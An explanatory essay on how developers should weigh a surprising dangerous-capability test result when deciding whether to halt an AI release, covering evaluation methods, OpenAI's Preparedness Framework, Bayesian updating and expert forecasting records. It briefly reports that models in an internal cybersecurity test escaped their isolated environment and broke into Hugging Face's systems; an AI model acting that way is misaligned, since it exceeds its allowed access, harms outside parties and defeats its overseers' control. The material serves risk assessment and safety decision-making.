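# When a dangerous-capability test contradicts what experts think possible: how to decide whether to halt an AI release

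## How a test result can stop a release

Before releasing a new AI model, a developer tests whether it could help someone cause severe harm. Sometimes a test indicates an ability that experts think no current model has, such as breaking into well-protected software without human help. The developer then has to decide whether to stop the release because of a result that many experts would attribute to a faulty test.

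A dangerous-capability test, or evaluation, measures whether a model can do something that would make severe harm easier. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. It compares an attacker's existing money, training, equipment and access to a partly built ladder, to which the model adds rungs. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds a rung but supplies no centrifuges, so it does little for a private person and possibly a good deal for a state that already has a nuclear industry. Cyberattacks happen entirely online, so a model can supply most of the ladder. An evaluator therefore has to specify which attacker the test concerns and how much that attacker could already do without the model.

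### Kinds of evaluation

Question benchmarks are the cheapest kind of test. The evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions and a computer marks the answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for every correct option in a list, is one of eight benchmarks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much AI help improves beginners' work in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) groups such questions with automated multi-step tasks that the model carries out itself. Developers can run both on a large scale with little human labour. A high score shows knowledge or skill under test conditions, but not whether anyone could use it to cause harm.

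In expert probing, usually called red-teaming, specialists pose as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. A virologist can follow up a vague answer or spot a subtle error that a fixed answer key would miss. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises the usual practice for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could act on it, and for rarely reporting a baseline of what a determined person could do with an ordinary web search. Red-teamers can therefore show that a model gives dangerous-looking help without showing that the help lets a user do more harm than they could without it.

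Controlled trials supply the missing baseline by comparing a treatment group, which typically has access to the AI model, with a control group. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* connects this design with "uplift studies" of risky tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports such a trial with 153 beginners in a laboratory. The main outcome was whether participants completed a linked sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with access to language models did so, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded in either group that the data fit a large drop in success about as well as a doubling.

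CSIS compares that trial with a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. The findings do not conflict, since writing a protocol and carrying it out are different steps, but they show how much results depend on the choice of task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* adds that the choice of participants and the length of the trial also matter, and warns that decision-makers often rely on such studies without clearly understanding when the studies' assumptions stop holding.

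A demonstration goes further than any of these, because the model has to produce something that works. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports both a benchmark score and a demonstration for Astra, a model with strong hacking skills. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in) for flaws that are already public. Because the model might have seen the answers during training (contamination), OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. In separate work led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. Contamination cannot explain an exploit for a flaw that nobody had published. Other people can also run the exploit to check that it works, though one success is little evidence of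 how often the model succeeds or against how many systems.

### What a developer does with the result

Leading developers have published policies that set out how they must respond to test results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before suitable protections are ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a detailed example, covers severe harm, by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three areas of capability and sets two levels, High and Critical, in each.

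| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or, with equipment attached, completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat unaided |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits across many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
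| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a short public summary, describes High capability as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as opening new ones. Neither level forbids release outright, but both require safeguards. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model, and security controls during development. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The 2025 text adds that OpenAI will halt further development at Critical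 until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

Testing begins with automated evaluations. OpenAI decides in advance what score suggests that the model may have reached one of the levels. Testers try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, by using the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later achieve.

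The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not reached the level, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an evaluation by outsiders. It considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a high score alone does not settle the question. If the model has reached a level, the group then judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation.

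OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can review them, and the board can reverse them. A test result can therefore stop a release only if people with their own ideas about what models can do decide that it should. If they think the ability is impossible, they may well explain the result away, and the framework leaves them room to do so when they assess the quality of the test.

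OpenAI is changing these rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company no longer thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, suited the systems it was building.

### Two meanings of "threshold"

OpenAI calls High and Critical "capability thresholds". A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Whether a model has reached that level doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

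People who must act before they know whether a model has a dangerous ability need a halt threshold. This is how probable it must be that the ability is present before they should stop the release. A company could define a capability threshold exactly and still leave its staff unsure whether to stop a launch at a 10% chance that the model has crossed it, or only at 60%.

OpenAI's framework defines its capability thresholds precisely but sets no numerical threshold for a halt, describing likelihood in words instead. The rules apply to any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not cover, and work on safeguards starts once a model "appears likely" to cross one, even without a formal finding. Two members of the advisory group could read the same test report, agree that the model has a one in six chance of reaching a threshold, and still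 disagree about whether the rules call for a halt.

### Belief and action

Whether a model has a dangerous ability is a factual question, answered with a probability. The decision to stop its release depends on that probability and on how much harm each possible mistake would do, whether that is releasing a model that has the ability or stopping one that doesn't.

For the question of fact, the standard tool is Bayes' rule. In words: the belief someone should hold after seeing a piece of evidence depends on the belief they held before and on how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

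posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior here is the feasibility prior, the probability someone assigned before the test that the model has the ability. The posterior is that probability after the result. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the model has the ability than if it doesn't.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has the ability, which is odds of 1 to 99 (all numbers here are invented). The test comes out positive for 80% of models that have the ability, missing the other 20%, and gives false alarms for 4% of models that lack it. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 80 divided by 4, or 20. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

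The expert now puts the chance that the ability is real at 17%, up from 1%, and still thinks the result is probably a false alarm. The same expert can want the release stopped without contradiction. A needless halt would delay the release by some weeks and lose some revenue, but if the ability is real, a release could put the means of severe harm into many hands. When that harm would be far larger than the loss from a halt, the threshold for halting can be well below 50%.

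Delaying a release can also harm people, so this reasoning doesn't justify a halt after every alarming test result. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) argues that a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers exploit them. Halting its release would withhold that help. The threshold for halting depends on how the harm from delay compares with the harm from release.

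Conversely, a person who is certain that a model has a dangerous ability may still favour releasing it because they think the safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI took that view of Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release as GPT‑6 Astra and classed it as the company's first at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

### What a halt can mean

"Stopping" a model can mean several measures, which differ in cost and in the harm they prevent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and a company can halt at any of them.

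Halting a release keeps the model from the public while the company continues to train and test it, and perhaps use it internally. This guards against misuse by customers, but not against theft of the model or harm it causes during internal testing or use. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

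Halting development means stopping training, or the internal work that gives a model tools and network access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after the Hugging Face incident and the first signs of Astra's abilities. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and resumed it on 28 August under new security requirements. Such a halt is more disruptive than a delayed launch because it also holds up the research that later models depend on.

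A company can limit who may use a model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. A company can also restrict one ability and release the rest of the model, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions.

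Any of these measures can serve as an interim hold, a short, reversible restriction while people check a surprising result. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in this way in August 2026, when it could not yet rule out Critical capability. An interim hold requires much less evidence than a permanent halt, because the company can lift it as soon as the result turns out to be a false alarm. Release is harder to reverse. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall the copies.

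## Where beliefs about feasibility come from, and how accurate they have been

Before a test, people have several ways of judging whether a model could have a dangerous ability. They extend the trend in what models can do, look at how earlier models performed, argue from principle that the task needs something a model lacks, or point out that nobody has done the task yet.

Extending a trend works best for a quantity that someone has measured repeatedly. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), describes how he predicted the spread of driverless taxis. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and he assumed that this share would roughly double each year, which gave 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for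 2030. Such repeated measurements rarely exist for dangerous abilities. If every model so far has failed to break into a hardened system, the record of failures would look the same whether the next model was close to succeeding or nowhere near. The failure of earlier models is therefore weak evidence unless the testers also recorded how far each one got.

Arguments from principle start from what the task requires. In biology, the usual argument is that a chatbot cannot teach someone to grow cells or assemble a virus because the work takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Mathematicians had an argument of the same form. Terence Tao, one of the most eminent, said in March 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

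A record of few or no successes gives a base rate. Mayland used one for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. He estimated that they had existed for about a century on average, and mathematicians had solved one. But that rate describes people working without AI. Similarly, the absence of AI-assisted biological attacks is weak evidence about whether one is feasible if few would-be attackers have had a capable model or have tried to use it.

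### One estimate, several claims

The claim that AI could help an amateur cause an epidemic combines at least three claims: the model has the knowledge, a novice could use that knowledge, and harm would follow. Someone who gives the whole claim a 2% probability has multiplied three probabilities, perhaps without noticing. Two experts can reach the same figure for opposite reasons, as in this invented case.

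| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | 90% | 5% |
| A novice could use it, if the model has it | 10% | 80% |
| Harm would follow, if a novice could use it | 20% | 45% |
| All three together | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| All three, once a test has proved the knowledge | 2% | 36% |

A test that shows the model has the knowledge barely changes Expert A's estimate but should alarm Expert B. If both had written down only their total estimates, nobody could have predicted whose estimate the test would change.

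*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates each step separately. It begins with the share of science undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and supposes that AI raises this share by 10 percentage points and produces significant results in a study of attack planning. The estimated yearly probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker then rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The uncertainty is large, but the calculation shows why the steps need separate numbers. Even a substantial gain in novice ability leaves an epidemic unlikely in any given year, yet the expected loss is still very high.

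### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Some experts put the probability of an ability extremely low because they have an argument that it is impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should adopt such a figure as it stands. They wrote about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, but their formula holds for any claim. Let X be "the model has the ability" and A be "the argument for impossibility is sound". Then

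P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The expert's figure is P(X | A), the probability of the ability (X) given that the argument (A) holds. The decision-maker needs P(X), which also includes the cases where the argument fails. An expert who calls something impossible has set P(X | A) to zero, but P(X) can still be well above zero.

Suppose the expert's argument gives the ability a probability of one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the probability of the ability if the argument is flawed is 10%. The first term of the formula is 0.000001 × 0.99, or just under one in a million. The second is 0.10 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The total is almost exactly one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. If we use 1% instead of 10%, the total is still about one in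 ten thousand. The expert's figure would account for most of the total only if the probability of the ability given a flawed argument were below about one in ten thousand.

A 1% chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In one sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. These rates are for published science, whereas an expert's informal judgement that a model "couldn't possibly" do something has usually had no review.

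"Probing the Improbable" (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) divides the possible flaws in a risk argument into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, also made a modelling error when he argued that the German V-2 rocket was impracticable, because he assumed it would use solid fuel. A similar error in AI would be to assume that a user asks the model one question at a time, when an attacker could give it software tools and let it work for days.

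Long chains of reasoning are especially likely to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, opened, physicists bounded the yearly risk that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at two in a billion. Their argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times their bound. Two researchers did find a gap, after the collider had been running for five years. The argument treated the survival of the Earth and the stars through billions of years of natural collisions as evidence of safety, but observers could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

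The same problem arose with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist's spoken estimate that the probability of a black-hole disaster there was below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

If the argument behind a moderate estimate is flawed, the true probability could as easily be lower as higher. But almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a million is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the figure. The same doubt lowers a claim of near-certainty, including a confident claim that a model has an ability. The formula doesn't make every remote danger a reason to stop, because independent arguments can greatly reduce the doubt. If two separate arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in ten thousand. Arguments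 about AI are often less independent than they look, since ten experts who all rely on the failure of last year's model are making the same argument.

Ord and colleagues concede that P(X | not A), the probability of X if the main argument fails, is the hardest term to estimate. There is seldom any data for it, but an evaluator can at least ask what other obstacles would remain. If hands-on skill turned out not to matter, for instance, a novice would still have to obtain materials and equipment.

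### Forecasts in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice compared expert expectations about AI and biology with what happened. In 2025 it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters, asking them, among other things, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments. It is hard even for experts, who answered 21.1% of its text-only questions correctly, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

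In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that models had probably also passed a second milestone, on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The respondents were well placed to judge, since most of the experts had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

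Their risk estimates suggest that many of them did not distinguish between an AI having knowledge and people being able to use it. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, the figure was 1.25%. An AI could score well without enabling millions of amateurs to make a virus, so a good score should raise the risk by much less. Medians from a small group are noisy, and a knowledgeable model might also help skilled attackers, but it looks as if respondents assumed that a good score implied most of the other steps needed to cause harm.

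In the second comparison, the experts erred in the other direction. The nonprofit Active Site ran the laboratory trial with 153 beginners that found no significant benefit from AI. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They were given objectives but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

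| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were only four. The people who ran the trial had also overestimated the success rate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that they had planned for rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

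The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they knew the most about the work. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. Biosecurity experts did better than the virologists but worse than the generalists. However, there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence for preferring generalists to specialists.

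An expert relying on the argument from tacit knowledge could have correctly predicted that novices would fail overall but been wrong about which tasks would stop them. The argument implies that cell culture should be hard for novices, because people normally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells by eye from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group and 69% of the AI group succeeded at it. Far more people failed at molecular cloning, which involves choosing DNA fragments and reagents, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences.

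Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's results and took a second survey, which asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This revision was modest given how surprising the results were, but it was defensible because the trial covered only beginners using the models of mid-2025. Respondents said that if a repeat with newer models found 25% success with AI against 5% without, they would raise their estimates, to a median of 0.7%.

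### Forecasts in mathematics

Mathematics is a cleaner test of feasibility judgements because the result doesn't depend on laboratory work or a novice's skill. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2030. The median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Mayland gave 40%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median date of December 2035 for an AI solving one independently, but only 17 people had contributed.

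On 8 September 2026 OpenAI settled one of the seven by publishing *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which proves that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In October the company announced solutions to at least 372 more long-standing problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

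When the Navier–Stokes proof appeared, Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and superforecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. Trends gave little warning either. In mid-August, three and a half weeks before the proof, METR judged in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that AI had probably sped up mathematical discovery but that the effect was hard to measure.

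Tao may have been right, in his argument from principle, that a proof would need new mathematics. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found mostly familiar ideas in an earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, but his first impression of Alpöge's proof was that it worked quite differently, so it may well contain new mathematics. If it does, Tao's mistake was to infer that AI was decades away from producing any.

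Not every forecaster was too cautious or wrong about AI. In 2025 Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would work through thousands of conjectures and solve a few prominent ones. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, instead bet against AI being able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He has since conceded, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026. A public bet with a definite condition is a more useful record than a general expression of doubt, because there is a point at which the bettor has to admit being wrong.

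The failures are only limited evidence of poor forecasting. An event with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, so one such surprise does not show that a forecaster was poorly calibrated. The panel's question also depended on recognition by the Clay Institute, which requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided how to treat Alpöge's proof. The 20% figure therefore combined doubt about AI with doubt about the prize rules.

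OpenAI had set its agents about 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so they solved roughly 9%. Someone who predicted failure on any particular problem would usually have been right. That is limited reassurance for a safety decision, because an attacker can try many targets and needs to succeed on only one.

### Whether benchmark scores bear on real-world feasibility

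In biology, experts underestimated a test score and overestimated what people could do in a laboratory. One could object that a surprising score should therefore hardly change anyone's view of real-world danger.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as beginners without it, whereas the laboratory trial found no clear gain from AI. Participants in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows a technique that text can only describe. SecureBio, which helped to create the virology test, acknowledges in *2025 in Review* that it is still an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk.

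But the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. A pooled analysis done after the fact estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A later model that gives correct DNA sequences might remove one of the obstacles that held these participants back.

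The objection also has more to do with biology than with benchmarks. It concerns the step from knowledge to use, which is larger in some fields than in others. A novice with a correct protocol still has weeks of manual work to do, while a computer-checked proof needs nothing further and a working exploit needs little more than a target. Even in cybersecurity, though, there is some gap between ability and harm. METR found in August 2026 that the number of software flaws known to have been exploited was growing significantly more slowly than the number of known flaws. A surprising benchmark score should therefore change the estimate of what the model knows by a lot. How much it should change the estimate of harm depends on how much of the remaining work is physical.

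### Setting the prior

Experts have erred in both directions, so adjusting every forecast on the assumption that AI always beats expectations would have made the forecasts for the laboratory trial worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found a similar pattern in a wider set of 38 questions, on which 169 people made predictions in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

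An organisation that relies on feasibility judgements should track how accurate they are in each domain. Suppose its advisers rated each of 40 hacking abilities as less than 5% likely to appear within a year, and eight of them appeared. When the same advisers give another hacking ability a 5% chance, the organisation should start from an estimate nearer 20%. Their record on hacking gives it no reason to adjust their estimates about laboratory work. The data will be sparse at first, and results within a domain tend to arrive together, since one strong model can prove dozens of judgements wrong in a week. Advisers also need to record their estimates before the test, because otherwise people will remember the surprises and forget the many cautious forecasts that came true.

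Widening the prior means considering a range of possible values and using their average. An expert who finds one in ten thousand and one in ten equally plausible should use about 5%. A value in between, such as 0.3%, would be far too low, because nearly all of the average comes from the one-in-ten estimate.

These adjustments matter most when the starting probability is tiny. With the likelihood ratio of 20 used earlier, a positive test raises a prior of one in a million to one in 50,000, which hardly anyone would act on. The same test raises the prior of one in a thousand, which allowed for a flawed argument, to about 2%.

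## How far one surprising result should change a belief

Suppose a panel of experts thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model can break into well-defended systems without human help. A test for this ability comes out positive for 90% of models that have it and 5% of models that lack it. (These numbers, like those in the later calculations about AI tests, are invented.) The model then tests positive. How likely is it now that the model has the ability?

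If the panel gave the same 1% estimate for 10,000 models and was right, 100 of them would have the ability, and 90 of those would test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 5%, or 495, would also test positive. Of the 585 positives, 90 would therefore be correct, or 15.4%. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so prior odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99.

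The panel should therefore put the probability that the model has the ability at about 15%. The model probably lacks it, because even with a test that is right 90% of the time, false alarms outnumber correct positives by more than five to one. But the panel should not go back to 1%, because the result has raised the probability fifteenfold.

How much one positive result should change a belief depends about equally on how likely the ability seemed before the test and on the test's false-alarm rate. This table shows the probability that the model has the ability after one positive result, for a test that detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present.

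| Prior | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

People who disagree about a result often argue about the prior, which is hard to settle, but evaluators can usually do more about the false-alarm rate.

### A second positive result

Suppose the developer runs a second test with the same error rates, and it is also positive. If the two tests are independent, meaning that a false alarm or a miss on one doesn't make the same error more likely on the other, their likelihood ratios multiply. The combined ratio is 18 × 18, or 324, so the odds become 324 to 99 and the probability about 77%. If the second test had been negative, it would have multiplied the odds by 10% divided by 95%, or about 0.105, and brought the probability down to about 2%.

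Now suppose the two tests share a flaw, perhaps because their tasks came from the same collection, and that this flaw accounts for 4 of the 5 percentage points of false alarms. Among models that lack the ability, the flaw makes both tests positive 4% of the time. In the other 96% of cases, each test independently gives a false alarm about 1% of the time, so both do about 0.01% of the time. Both tests are therefore positive for about 4.01% of models that lack the ability and for 81% (90% × 90%) of models that have it. The combined likelihood ratio is 81 divided by 4.01, or about 20, and the posterior is about 17%. The second positive multiplies the odds by only 1.12, whereas an independent one would multiply them by 18.

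The LessWrong essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* says that someone who tests positive for COVID-19 on a rapid antigen test should follow it with a PCR test, or at least a different brand of rapid test, because repeating the same test may repeat the same error.

More positive results from a flawed test can even make a claim less probable. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated this effect for police identity parades. They used estimates from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also supposed that 1% of parades are biased, so that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise it to 95%.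 Even if one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Real witnesses make mistakes, so a long run of unanimous witnesses suggests that something other than the suspect's guilt is producing the agreement.

The same thing happens with the two flawed tests if the developer adds more tests that share the flaw. After ten positives in a row, the probability that the model has the ability is down to about 8%, and after twenty it is below 4%. A model with the ability should fail one test in ten, so twenty straight passes would be unusual for it, but the flaw produces a pass every time. This assumes that a capable model's failures are independent. If a capable model passed every time, the probability would level off instead of falling.

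### Why an extreme score cannot make up for a doubtful test

It is natural to think that a sufficiently high score must settle the matter. Suppose a model that lacks the ability has a 10% chance of solving any one task by luck. The chance that it solves all 20 tasks in a test is then one in 10²⁰, which seems to leave the ability as the only explanation. But a model can also score well because the test is faulty:

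P(score | no ability) = P(fault) × P(score | fault) + P(no fault) × P(score | no fault, no ability)

As the score gets more extreme, the last term shrinks towards zero, but the term for a faulty test stays the same. If there is a 4% chance that the answers have leaked, and a model with the answers would solve every task, then P(score | no ability) is at least 4%. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/0.04, or 25, even if every model with the ability would get a perfect score. A prior of 1% can then rise to about 20% at most. Using 40 tasks instead of 20 would make a lucky score far less likely but wouldn't change that limit.

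Courts faced this problem with DNA evidence. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken recall in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* that some of the first experts to present such evidence testified that false positives were impossible. They argue that even a small probability of a false positive can matter greatly. If one unrelated person in a billion would match a sample by coincidence, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in a thousand cases, then a reported match has a likelihood ratio of about a thousand rather than a billion.

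One positive result raises a prior of 1% above 50% only if the test's false-alarm rate is below about 0.9%. To be 95% confident that the rate is under 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 trials, with no false alarms, on models that lack the ability. Repeated runs of a single model don't count as separate trials if the same fault would affect all of them, and trials on old models provide little evidence about a fault that affects only new ones. Evaluators will often have to estimate the rate by judgement. If the lowest rate they can defend is 5%, they can justify a likelihood ratio of at most 20.

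One surprising score can justify a larger change in belief when a fault in the test would be unlikely to produce that score. For example, leaked answers can explain a perfect score on last year's tasks, but not on tasks written yesterday.

### Hume and Price on reports of improbable events

David Hume considered a similar problem in 1748, when he asked whether testimony could ever make a miracle believable. He answered that it could, but only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. Someone who hears that a dead man has come back to life should compare the probability that the witness is lying or mistaken with the probability that the man really rose, and "always reject the greater miracle."

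Hume's maxim is nearly right for a test with two possible results. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, finds that it gives the correct answer for a yes/no test for a rare genetic condition. He credits Hume with implicitly identifying what people now call the base rate fallacy, the habit of judging a result without asking how common the condition is. In the hacking test example, a false alarm (5%) is more probable than the ability was beforehand (1%), so by the maxim the panel should not believe the result. The panel doesn't, because it puts the probability of the ability at only 15% after the test. The maxim is less useful for deciding how much a belief should change.

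Richard Price, a minister and a pioneer of actuarial science, thought the maxim was wrong. He presented Thomas Bayes's paper on probability to the Royal Society in December 1763, after Bayes had died. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (Stigler, 2013) argues that Price almost surely began working on the paper because he was looking for a defence against Hume.

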